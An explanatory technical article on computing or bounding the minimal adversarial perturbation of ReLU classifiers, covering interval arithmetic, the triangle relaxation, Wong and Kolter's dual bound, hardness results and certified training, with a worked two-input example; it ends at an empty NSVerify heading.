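# Finding minimal adversarial perturbations with neural network verifiers: MIPVerify, NSVerify, dual relaxations and reachability with binary search

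## The smallest input change that alters a classification, and what can be proved about it

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. In 2013 researchers found that very slight changes to an input can change the class a deep network assigns. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The smallest alteration that changes the class of a given input is the minimal adversarial perturbation, and its size, written ε*, is the minimum adversarial distance.

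Searching for adversarial examples cannot determine ε*, because a smaller alteration than the one found may still exist. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that several defences seemed successful when they were published, having been tested only against heuristic attacks, but other researchers later designed attacks that defeated them. Neural network verifiers are programs that use the network's weights either to prove that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance or to compute ε* itself.

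### Scores, margins and the definition of ε*

The verifiers discussed here work on ReLU networks. A neuron in such a network multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through the activation function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The neuron is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. The last layer has no ReLU and produces one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Once you fix which neurons are on and which are off, the rest of the network's computation is linear, and most methods for computing ε* depend on this.

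Suppose the network correctly assigns the input x0 to class c. For a rival class j, the margin at an input x is

g_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x),

the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. An input is adversarial when some margin is zero or negative. Authors differ on whether a tie counts. Counting it is convenient, since a smallest distance then exists, and not merely a limit that adversarial inputs approach without reaching. The minimum adversarial distance is

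ε* = min ‖x − x0‖p over all inputs x with g_j(x) ≤ 0 for at least one rival j.

The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "maximum allowable disturbance" for the size of the smallest input change that alters a classification. The minimum and the maximum are the same number because every smaller change leaves the classification the same.

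The subscript p indicates the norm, which is how the size of a change is measured. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the l2 norm is straight-line length, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. Distances in different norms are not comparable. An l∞ change of 0.1 can alter all 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by 0.1 each, which gives an l1 size of 78.4. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report that attacks on a toy MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer succeeded at average distances of 0.081 in l∞, 1.20 in l2 and 11.5 in l1. Verification papers favour l∞ and, less often, l1, because linear constraints can exactly describe the set of inputs within a given distance in either norm.

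The definition above is untargeted, meaning that the change can lead to any wrong class. A targeted distance is the size of the smallest change that leads to one particular wrong class, and the untargeted ε* is the smallest of these distances. For a classifier of the ten digits, finding ε* means solving either nine targeted problems or one problem that covers all nine wrong classes.

Tjeng and colleagues also require x to be a valid input, such as an image whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1. Dropping this condition admits more candidates, so it can lower the minimum distance but not raise it. A radius proved safe without the pixel limits is therefore also safe with them. However, an adversarial example that violates the limits gives no upper bound on the minimum distance when they apply.

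### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one hidden layer of three neurons:

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, z3 = −x1.

There are two classes, so there is one margin:

g = 3 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + ReLU(z3).

The starting point is x0 = (0, 0), where every neuron receives 0 and the margin is 3. Distance is measured in the l∞ norm, so the points within distance ε of x0 form the square where x1 and x2 both lie between −ε and ε.

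The lowest margin inside that square is exactly 3 − 2ε. The sum ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) equals the largest of 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. In terms of the inputs, these are 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2x1, and none of them can exceed 2ε in the square. The third ReLU enters with a plus sign and can only raise the margin, so g is never below 3 − 2ε. The point (ε, 0) attains this value, because there z1 = z2 = ε and the third neuron is off. The lowest margin reaches zero at ε = 1.5, so ε* = 1.5, with a minimal adversarial perturbation at (1.5, 0).

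Every point on the right-hand edge of the square, from (1.5, −1.5) to (1.5, 1.5), has margin zero, so two correct solvers may return different perturbations for the same ε*. In this example, ε* is also 1.5 under the l1 and l2 norms, because the l1 and l2 sizes of a change are never smaller than its l∞ size, and (1.5, 0) has size 1.5 in all three norms.

### A decision and an optimisation

We can use the formula 3 − 2ε to answer two questions that the literature often treats together. The decision problem is to determine whether radius ε is safe, meaning that the lowest margin within ε is positive. The optimisation problem is to find the radius at which the lowest margin first reaches zero.

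The lowest margin never rises as the region grows, so a radius is safe exactly when it is below ε*. A program that answers the decision question can therefore approximate ε* by bisection, as Tjeng and colleagues note. Ten yes-or-no answers narrow an interval of length 1 to about 0.001. Conversely, anyone who knows ε* can answer the decision question for every radius.

A drawback of checking only one radius is that someone has to choose it. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a proof at a negligible radius may give little evidence of real robustness, while at a very large radius the altered input may differ so much from the original that a new classification is reasonable. Fixing the radius does make it easy to compare networks by their adversarial accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and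 that have no adversarial example within the radius.

### Neuron bounds and interval arithmetic

Algebra was enough for three neurons, but for thousands, a verifier usually begins by computing neuron bounds, which are proved lower and upper limits, l and u, on the value z entering each ReLU while the input stays in the region. The method that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic, which goes through the network layer by layer and treats the neurons in each layer as if they varied independently. The lower limit of a weighted sum is calculated from the lower limit of each incoming value with a positive weight and the upper limit of each one with a negative weight. The upper limit of the sum uses the opposite limits. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)], which is then used to compute the bounds for the next layer.

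In the example, z1 and z2 both lie in [−2ε, 2ε] and z3 lies in [−ε, ε]. After the ReLUs the intervals are [0, 2ε], [0, 2ε] and [0, ε]. The margin is then at least

3 − 2ε − 2ε + 0 = 3 − 4ε,

which is positive for every radius below 0.75. Interval arithmetic proves half of the true distance.

The missing half comes from assuming that z1 and z2 can both reach 2ε at once. This would require x2 to equal both ε and −ε, which is impossible, but interval arithmetic does not track the input that the two neurons share. The bounds on the neurons themselves were exact here, and Tjeng and colleagues note that this always holds for the first layer, where the inputs vary independently. The bounds become loose when later layers combine neurons that depend on the same inputs, and in a deep network each loose interval is used to compute the next.

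Neuron bounds also determine which ReLUs are stable. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on throughout the region and the ReLU returns its input unchanged. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is off throughout the region and the ReLU outputs 0. In both cases the ReLU is stable, and the verifier can replace it exactly with a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and the bounds do not determine which case applies.

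At x0 = (0, 0), all three neurons of the example are unstable at every positive radius, since each receives exactly 0 there. At x0 = (1, 0) with radius 0.4, z1 and z2 both lie in [0.2, 1.8] and are always on, while z3 lies in [−1.4, −0.6] and is always off. The margin within this square is therefore 3 − 2x1, and its lowest value is 0.2, so the radius is safe. Interval arithmetic carried through to the margin would give a lower bound of 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, which does not prove the radius safe. But its neuron bounds show that the network is linear in this region, and a linear function is easy to minimise over a square. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic this way, as a quick first pass before a more precise method.

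### Which way each bound points

The direction of these bounds is easy to confuse, partly because there are two quantities to bound: the lowest margin at a fixed radius and the distance ε*.

If an attack finds an input whose margin is zero or negative, then ε* is at most the distance to that input. In the example, an attack that changed only x2 would reach margin zero at (0, 3) and report a distance of 3, which is a correct upper bound but twice the true value. An attack that fails gives no bound, and *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) states explicitly that failure at radius ε does not guarantee safety at radius ε.

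A relaxation replaces the exact problem with a simpler one that allows everything the real network can do and some things it cannot. Interval arithmetic is the crudest relaxation. The lowest margin in the simpler problem is at or below the true one, so if it is positive, the radius is safe and ε* is larger. A certified radius is one within which a verifier has proved that no adversarial example exists, and it is a lower bound on ε*. If the relaxed margin is zero or negative, the radius may or may not be safe. At ε = 1, interval arithmetic gives a lowest margin of −1 for the example, where the true value is 1.

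| Result at radius ε | What follows about ε* |
|---|---|
| An attack finds an adversarial example | ε* ≤ ε |
| An attack finds none | Nothing |
| A relaxation gives a positive lowest margin | ε* > ε |
| A relaxation gives a zero or negative lowest margin | Nothing |

Papers on training often state the same facts in terms of loss, which training minimises and which typically grows as the margin shrinks. The worst-case loss is the highest loss within the radius. A relaxation gives an *upper* bound on the worst-case loss, which is a *lower* bound on the margin and leads to a *lower* bound on ε*. Attacks instead give a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Tjeng and colleagues describe the two main families of robust training in these terms, with adversarial training minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss and certified training an upper bound.

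A lower bound and an upper bound together bracket ε*. For the example, the bracket so far is 0.75 to 3. On a two-layer toy MNIST network, Weng and colleagues report a certified radius of 0.0309 from their fast method, an exact distance of 0.0777, and a distance of 0.0806 from an attack, all in the l∞ norm and averaged over 100 images with randomly chosen target classes. The attack's distance was about 4% above the exact one, while the certified radius was too small by a factor of 2.5. Identifying the looser bound required the exact value, so one can't assume from this result that attacks are generally the better guide.

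### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe region as safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query correctly. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and a certified radius of 0 is always valid. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as the example shows at radius 1. A complete method can answer the decision question at any radius, and some complete methods compute ε* directly.

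Liu and colleagues let a verifier answer that a property holds, that it is violated, or that the result is unknown. They warn that a method built on approximation may return "violated" for a property that actually holds. From an incomplete verifier, "violated" therefore means only that the property was not proved, unless the verifier also returns an actual adversarial input. A complete verifier is guaranteed to resolve a query only if its run finishes. Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit it behaves like an incomplete verifier and resolves only some of the queries. Allowing more time can increase the number it resolves.

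### How hard the exact problem is

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early complete verifier of the same name, argues that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given l∞ radius, against one rival class, is a problem of this form. A short certificate makes a "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem quick to check, but a method that always found the answer in polynomial time would give one for every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked this way. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

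The argument turns 3-SAT, a logic problem, into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "A or B or not C". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), where each q is a variable or its negation. This is 1 if at least one q is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The output is the sum of these values, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them are satisfied.

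In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found gaps in the original proof, though they did not doubt its conclusion. Inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs a component that forces each one close to 0 or 1, but the original component also allows values in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which claims that a "yes" is quick to check. The original used the input itself as the certificate, without showing that it could be written in few enough digits. Their certificate instead lists which ReLUs are on and which are off. With those fixed, the check becomes a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear constraints), which fast algorithms can solve.

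Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that certifying safety for such networks is hard over any input region that contains an open set. This includes a ball of any positive radius in any of the usual norms, so the difficulty comes from the network rather than an unusual choice of region.

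Guaranteed approximations are also hard to compute. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on ε* within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true value for every ReLU network with n neurons. Here o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.2.

The proof starts from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every element. The network has one input for each of the d sets, and all inputs are 0 at x0. A set counts as chosen when its input exceeds 1 − 1/d. For each element, the network takes the maximum input among the sets that contain it, and it outputs the minimum of these maxima, so the classification changes only when the chosen sets cover every element. The l1 distance to the nearest adversarial example is then roughly the number of sets in the smallest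 cover. Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate that number to better than a logarithmic factor unless P = NP.

This theorem applies only to the l1 norm. In the l∞ norm, every cover in the construction lies at a distance of about 1, whatever its size, so the same argument does not work. The construction also treats a maximum over many inputs as one node. A network built only from ReLUs needs several neurons for each maximum, so the constant in front of ln n depends on how one counts, but the growth is still logarithmic. Certified radii remain valid under the theorem, since every sound relaxation still gives a true lower bound. However, a fast relaxation cannot guarantee that its bound is within the approximation factor the theorem rules out on every network.

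All of these results concern the worst case over all networks as their size grows, so they don't rule out easier special cases. Sälzer and Lange derive one from their proof. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the problem takes only polynomial time, because one can try every on/off pattern and solve a linear program for each. Stable ReLUs have a fixed on/off state, so only the unstable ones add patterns to try. Twenty unstable ReLUs give about a million patterns, which is feasible, but three hundred give about 10^90, which is not.

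In principle, the problem also gets easier when the network has few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that enumerates the regions of input space on which the network is linear. Its running time is proportional to n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial, for d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per layer. In the running example, the lines z1 = 0, z2 = 0 and z3 = 0 cut the plane into six such regions, so two of the eight conceivable on/off patterns have no region. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do essentially better in general, assuming that 3-SAT requires exponential time.

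Taken at face value, that formula is discouraging even for small networks. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. For these networks the formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51. They still proved several properties of the networks, because many of the 300 ReLUs turned out not to matter during the search. Tjeng and colleagues later verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, which they similarly attribute to a large fraction of the ReLUs being provably stable over the small regions in question.

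## Testing one radius with a relaxed network: the dual bound of Wong and Kolter

Interval arithmetic proves only half of the true distance in the running example, because it ignores that neurons share inputs. A tighter relaxation keeps every weighted sum in the network exact and approximates only the ReLUs. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) showed how to bound the lowest margin of such a relaxed network with one backward pass and no optimisation solver. They wanted the bound for training robust networks, but it applies to any ReLU network, however it was trained.

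### The adversarial polytope

Wong and Kolter use the term "adversarial polytope" for the set of all score vectors the network can produce from inputs within distance ε of x0. The radius is safe exactly when every point in this set gives the correct class a higher score than each rival. The running example has only one margin, and its reachable values form the interval from 3 − 2ε to 3 + ε.

In larger networks, each on/off pattern of the ReLUs contributes one convex piece with flat sides to the set, and the pieces together are usually not convex, despite the name "polytope". Finding the lowest margin over this set is the NP-hard problem described above. Wong and Kolter's method encloses the set in a larger convex one. If the lowest margin over that larger set is positive, the radius is safe.

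The bound loses accuracy because the convex enclosure it uses is larger than the smallest possible one. The smallest convex enclosure would give the exact answer, since margins are linear in the scores and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set that contains it. But computing that enclosure is no easier than solving the original problem.

### The triangle relaxation and its linear program

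The enclosure comes from relaxing each unstable ReLU separately. Between its neuron bounds l and u, the graph of a ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this graph is the triangle with those three corners. If z is the value entering the ReLU and a is its output, three inequalities describe the triangle:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

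The third inequality's boundary is the line joining the two ends of the graph, with slope u/(u − l). Ehlers (2017) introduced this relaxation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* as one component of a complete verifier. Ehlers took l and u from interval arithmetic, then tightened them by minimising and maximising each neuron's value over the relaxed network. Tighter bounds give smaller triangles, so repeating the process can tighten the bounds further.

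Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle gives a linear program. Its variables are the inputs and the values z and a of every neuron. The program minimises the margin subject to these constraints:

- each input lies within ε of its value in x0;
- each z equals the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus the bias;
- a = z for a ReLU that is always on, and a = 0 for one that is always off;
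- the three triangle inequalities hold for each unstable ReLU.

In the running example, l = −u for every neuron, so each upper line has slope 1/2. The program minimises 3 − a1 − a2 + a3. The upper lines give a1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + ε and a2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + ε, so a1 + a2 is at most x1 + 2ε. Since a3 cannot be negative, the margin is at least 3 − 2ε − x1. This bound is lowest at x1 = ε, where it equals 3 − 3ε, and a feasible point attains it. The program therefore proves every radius below 1.0 safe, compared with 0.75 for interval arithmetic and a true distance of 1.5.

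Solving such programs is feasible for a single input but takes a lot of computation for many inputs, because each image requires one program per rival class, and the best neuron bounds require two more per neuron. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 CPU-years in experiments that solved the programs exactly for small and medium networks.

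### Deriving the dual bound

Duality avoids solving the program. To get a lower bound on a minimum, one can drop some constraints and add penalty terms in their place. Here the constraints to drop are the equations for the weighted sums. Give each neuron a number s, its dual variable, and add

s × (z − weighted sum − bias)

to the margin. Wherever the equations hold, these terms are zero and the margin does not change. Now minimise the new expression without requiring the equations to hold. Removing constraints can only lower a minimum or leave it the same, so the result is at or below the linear program's minimum. This is true for any values of s, which is why a poor choice gives a weaker bound but never a false one.

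Without the equations, nothing links one neuron to another, and the minimisation splits into a separate small problem for each. Treat the margin as a final neuron with s = −1, the only value that keeps the minimum finite. For any other neuron, let r be the number its output receives from the next layer: multiply each outgoing weight by the s of the neuron it leads to, and add the results. A positive r means that raising this output would lower the margin. Collecting terms, the neuron contributes the minimum of

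s·z − r·a

over the values of z and a that its relaxed ReLU allows.

For an always-off ReLU, a is 0, so choosing s = 0 makes the contribution zero. For an always-on ReLU, a equals z, so choosing s = r makes the contribution zero. For an unstable ReLU, the minimum of a linear function over a triangle occurs at a corner, so the contribution is the smallest of 0, s·l and (s − r)·u. The best choice of s depends on the sign of r.

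If r is positive, set s = r·u/(u − l). The second and third numbers then both equal s·l, which is negative. A larger s would lower the second number and a smaller s would lower the third, so this choice is best for the neuron alone.

If r is negative, we set s = α·r for any α between 0 and 1. Then neither s·l nor (s − r)·u is negative, and the contribution is 0. Every α in this range gives a valid bound, but the choice affects what the earlier layers receive. Geometrically, α is the slope of a line through the origin, and the constraint a ≥ αz replaces the two lower edges of the triangle. This constraint is a ≥ 0 when α = 0, a ≥ z when α = 1, and a weighted average of the two for values in between.

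So each layer's s values determine the r values of the layer before it. The calculation starts at the margin and moves backwards through the network's weights, much as backpropagation does. Backpropagation multiplies by 1 at a neuron that is on and by 0 at one that is off. The dual pass does the same at stable neurons but multiplies by a fraction at unstable ones.

When the pass reaches the inputs, each input coordinate has also received a number r. Adding everything up gives the closed-form bound:

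lowest margin ≥ −Σ s·b − Σ r·x0 − ε Σ |r| + Σ l·max(s, 0).

The first sum covers the biases b of all neurons, including the margin. The second and third cover the input coordinates, and the fourth covers the unstable ReLUs. The first two terms give the value at x0 of a linear function that replaces the network. The third is the most that an l∞ change of size ε can lower that function, which happens when every coordinate moves by ε in the direction that lowers it. The last term is the amount the bound loses because the upper lines pass above the origin. For other norms, only the third term changes, with Σ |r| replaced by the Euclidean length of r for l2 changes and by the largest |r| for l1 changes.

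### The bound in the running example

The margin is 3 − a1 − a2 + a3. Starting from s = −1 gives r = 1, 1 and −1 at the outputs a1, a2 and a3. The first two ReLUs have positive r and upper slope 1/2, so each passes back s = 1/2. The third has negative r, so it passes back s = −α.

The first input feeds the three neurons with weights 1, 1 and −1, so it receives 1/2 + 1/2 + α = 1 + α. The second input feeds them with weights 1, −1 and 0 and receives 0. The only bias is the 3 in the margin, and x0 is zero, so the first two terms of the bound come to 3. The third term is −(1 + α)ε. The first two ReLUs each add −2ε × 1/2 = −ε to the fourth term, and the third adds nothing. Altogether,

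lowest margin ≥ 3 − (3 + α)ε.

| Method | Lowest margin is at least | Proves radii below |
|---|---|---|
| Dual bound, α = 1 | 3 − 4ε | 0.75 |
| Dual bound, α = 1/2 | 3 − 3.5ε | 6/7 ≈ 0.857 |
| Dual bound, α = 0 | 3 − 3ε | 1.0 |
| Exact calculation | 3 − 2ε | 1.5 |

The best slope, α = 0, matches the linear program. The worst, α = 1, does no better than interval arithmetic.

### Neuron bounds from the same formula

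The triangles require bounds l and u for every unstable neuron, and loose bounds enlarge the triangles in every later layer. Wong and Kolter obtain these bounds from the same formula. It bounds any linear function of a layer's outputs, so it can bound the value z entering a neuron, not just a margin. Applying it to z gives l, and applying it to −z and changing the sign gives u.

The procedure computes bounds layer by layer, starting with the first hidden layer. There, the exact bounds on each neuron are its value at x0 plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. These bounds determine the first layer's triangles, which the formula then uses to bound the second layer, and so on up to the margins.

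The gain over interval arithmetic can be very large in deep networks. Wong and Kolter tried random networks with two inputs, two outputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. In one of them, the first output varied between 1.81 and 1.85 at ε = 0.05. Their convex enclosure followed the true set closely, while interval arithmetic gave that output a range of −11.68 to 13.47. At ε = 0.25 the enclosure was much looser, because more neurons were unstable and their triangles were larger.

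The neuron bounds also take the most computation. The terms Σ |r| and Σ l·max(s, 0) require separate values for every input coordinate and every unstable neuron, so the program must send one vector through the network for each. Wong and Kolter call the direct calculation completely infeasible for images the size of those in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### Why they fixed the slope

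Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line, at every unstable neuron instead of searching for good slopes. The factor at a neuron is u/(u − l) if r is positive and α if r is negative, so this choice makes it the same for both signs, and the whole pass reduces to multiplying matrices. A program can then compute the products once for all targets in a layer and extend them by one layer at each step. With any other α, the factor would depend on the sign of r, which differs from one target to the next, so each margin and each neuron bound would need its own pass.

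The paper's appendix gives another justification, that u/(u − l) is the largest α that does not worsen the neuron's own term. The corner calculation above shows that no α between 0 and 1 worsens that term, so this argument does not favour one slope over another, and the computational saving is a better reason to choose u/(u − l).

Fixing the slope makes the relaxation looser. With equal slopes above and below, the triangle becomes a band between two parallel lines, and Liu and colleagues show that the fixed-slope dual is identical to this parallel relaxation. The band allows a ReLU's output to fall as low as l·u/(u − l), although a real ReLU's output is never negative. In the example, the third neuron's relaxed output can fall to −ε/2, which accounts for the whole difference between 3 − 3ε and 3 − 3.5ε and reduces the certified radius from 1.0 to 6/7.

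### Where the rest of the gap comes from

Even with the best slope, the certified radius is only 1.0, while the true distance is 1.5. The gap arises because the program relaxes the ReLUs one at a time. Looser-than-necessary bounds or triangles don't explain it, since the neuron bounds in the example are exact and each triangle is the tightest possible convex relaxation of its own ReLU.

Take ε = 1 and the input (1, 0), where z1 = z2 = 1. The real outputs are both 1 and the margin is 1, but the triangles allow both outputs to be 1.5, which gives a margin of 0. The point (1, 1.5) lies in the first neuron's triangle because it is a weighted average of two real points, (2, 2) and (−2, 0). The first neuron reaches those points at the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while the second reaches them at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No single mixture of inputs produces the required average for both neurons, but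 the relaxation still allows both outputs to be 1.5 because each triangle constrains only one neuron.

A constraint on both neurons together would close the gap. As the solution by hand showed, a1 + a2 never exceeds 2ε in the real network, and adding that inequality to the linear program raises its minimum to the exact value, 3 − 2ε. In a large network, it is hard to find a useful set of such constraints without making the program too big. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) includes constraints of this type in the dual, each with its own non-negative multiplier, and the result is still a valid lower bound for every choice of multipliers and slopes.

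Salman and colleagues describe two further sources of looseness in deeper networks. The neuron bounds form a box, which doesn't capture how neurons in the same layer vary together. Each layer's bounds also depend on those of earlier layers, so errors build up with depth. They use the term "convex relaxation barrier" for the limit on all methods that relax neurons separately. This limit applies to Wong and Kolter's dual because a dual bound cannot exceed the minimum of the linear program it comes from.

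### Training networks to improve the bound

Wong and Kolter compensated for the looseness of the bound by using it to train the network. Common training losses depend only on the differences between scores, so replacing each difference with its dual bound gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss within the radius. Every step of the calculation, including the neuron bounds, is differentiable, so ordinary gradient-based training can minimise this upper bound.

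Their main experiment used MNIST and an l∞ radius of 0.1. The network had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, a fully connected layer of 100 neurons, and an output layer for the ten digits. Training ran for 100 passes over the data. Some runs failed to converge when they started at the full radius, but starting at 0.05 and increasing the radius steadily over the first 50 passes solved this. The run took about five hours on one graphics card and required between a hundred and a thousand times the computation of ordinary training.

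They compared the result with an ordinarily trained network, and did the same on three other datasets: Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), HAR (smartphone sensor readings of human activity) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In the table below, the attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that increase the loss. The proved limit is the share of test inputs that the dual bound could not certify, so no attack within the radius can cause a higher error rate.

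| Dataset and radius | Training | Test error | Error under PGD | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | on the dual bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | on the dual bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR, 0.05 | on the dual bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
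| SVHN, 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | on the dual bound | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(For SVHN, the paper's running text gives slightly different figures, 34.52% under attack and a limit of 42.09%.)

For the robust MNIST network, the adversarial accuracy at radius 0.1 is thus between 94.18% and 95.89%. Wong and Kolter knew of only one earlier proven limit for MNIST at this radius, an error rate of 35%. Robust training raised test error by less than one percentage point on MNIST but more than doubled it on Fashion-MNIST. Tjeng and colleagues later applied their exact method to networks that Wong and others shared with them.

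The same bound also gives each image a certified radius, the largest ε at which the bound still proves safety. Wong and Kolter found it with Newton's method, which took five or six steps per image. For correctly classified images, the certified radius was around 0.007 on the ordinary network and around 0.1 on the robust one. These are lower bounds on ε*, so the true distances may not have grown by the same factor. Part of the increase comes from the bound becoming tighter.

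In a follow-up, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation needed for training. The original calculation grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons because it uses a separate vector for every input and unstable neuron. They instead sent a small number of random vectors through the network and estimated the sums from the results. They drew the entries from the Cauchy distribution because, if you weight independent Cauchy numbers by the values r and add them, the median absolute value of the total is Σ |r|. This works only because the fixed slope makes the pass linear. Since an estimate is not a proof, they used it during training and computed the exact bound at test time. With ten random vectors, one pass over MNIST took less than a minute.

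The saving allowed larger networks. On MNIST, the proved limit on error at radius 0.1 fell from 5.82% to 3.67% for a single network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network with more than 100,000 hidden neurons had a proved limit of 46.1% at radius 2/255, compared with the best earlier limit of 80%. Wong and colleagues lowered this to 36.4% with a cascade, a series of networks in which each handles the inputs that the earlier ones cannot certify. At 8/255, the radius more common in work on attacks, the best limit was about 71%, and the test error without an attack was almost as high.

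Later researchers mostly stopped training on this bound. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports that the loosest relaxations, especially interval arithmetic, worked best in training because they give a smoother loss. The leading methods now combine such bounds with adversarial attacks during training and verify the trained network by branch and bound. The resulting networks are still much less accurate on unaltered inputs than adversarially trained ones.

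### Why the bound is tight on some networks and loose on others

Training on the dual bound can succeed by raising the true margins or by closing the gap between them and the bound. In the formula, stable ReLUs introduce no error, while each unstable ReLU with a positive s subtracts from the bound. Training can therefore close the gap by pushing neurons to be always on or always off within the radius. In the robust MNIST network, Wong and Kolter found few unstable neurons in any layer, and about 90% of the neurons in the last hidden layer were always off.

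The term ε Σ |r| also pushes the weights toward zero, and many of the robust network's filters ended up partly or entirely zero. Wong and colleagues regard this as a defect because much of the network's capacity goes unused. The unused capacity helps explain why accuracy on unaltered inputs is lower.

Wong and Kolter also solved the linear program exactly for comparison. The dual bound almost matched the exact solution on the robust network but was much looser on random and ordinarily trained networks. On HAR, they trained a network with one hidden layer at radii from 0.05 to 1, and the proved limit on the error stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the error under a simple one-step attack. A tight bound does not imply a good classifier, because at radius 1 the test error was 81.8% even without an attack.

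Ordinary and adversarial training don't encourage stable neurons, so the triangles on those networks stay large. Salman and colleagues compared two networks with the same layers on MNIST at radius 0.1. For the network trained on the dual bound, the dual method gave an upper bound of 18.3% on the error, and the exact error was 14.5%. For the adversarially trained network, it gave an upper bound of 71.3%, although the true error was at most 34.4%. A low certified radius from this method is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile, unless the network was trained for the bound.

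### Choosing the slopes after all

Since every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, later methods could improve it by choosing α differently, without a new proof of soundness. Salman and colleagues show that the fixed choice of α gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which obtains larger certified radii by using each neuron's bounds to choose a slope that keeps the lower line close to the ReLU.

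Choosing the slope α that brings the line αz closest to the ReLU is only a rule of thumb, because the best slope depends on the rest of the network as well as on the neuron. The area between the line and the ReLU is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, so the rule gives α = 0 when |l| > u and α = 1 when |l| < u. In the running example |l| = u, so every slope leaves the same area, yet the certified radius ranges from 0.75 to 1.0 depending on α.

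One can instead search for the slopes that maximise the bound. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) points out that this search is not convex in Wong and Kolter's backward-pass form, so it may miss the best bound. The paper uses a different form of the dual that is convex and has the same optimum as Ehlers's linear program. In *Fast and Complete* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues accept the non-convex problem and run gradient steps on the slopes, clipping them to the range from 0 to 1. The bound is sound even if the search stops early. Xu, Zhang and colleagues report that this can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program, which made it practical to repeat inside branch and bound.

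If the neuron bounds are fixed, the best slopes can at most match the linear program's bound. But the neuron bounds of later layers also depend on the slopes of earlier ones, and Xu and colleagues use the gradient steps to improve both together. This shrinks the triangles during the search, so the final bound can exceed the minimum of a linear program built on the original neuron bounds. The running example has only one hidden layer, whose neuron bounds are already exact, so the search only lowers α from 1/2 to 0, which raises the certified radius from 6/7 to 1.0.

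## An exact yes or no at one radius: NSVerify

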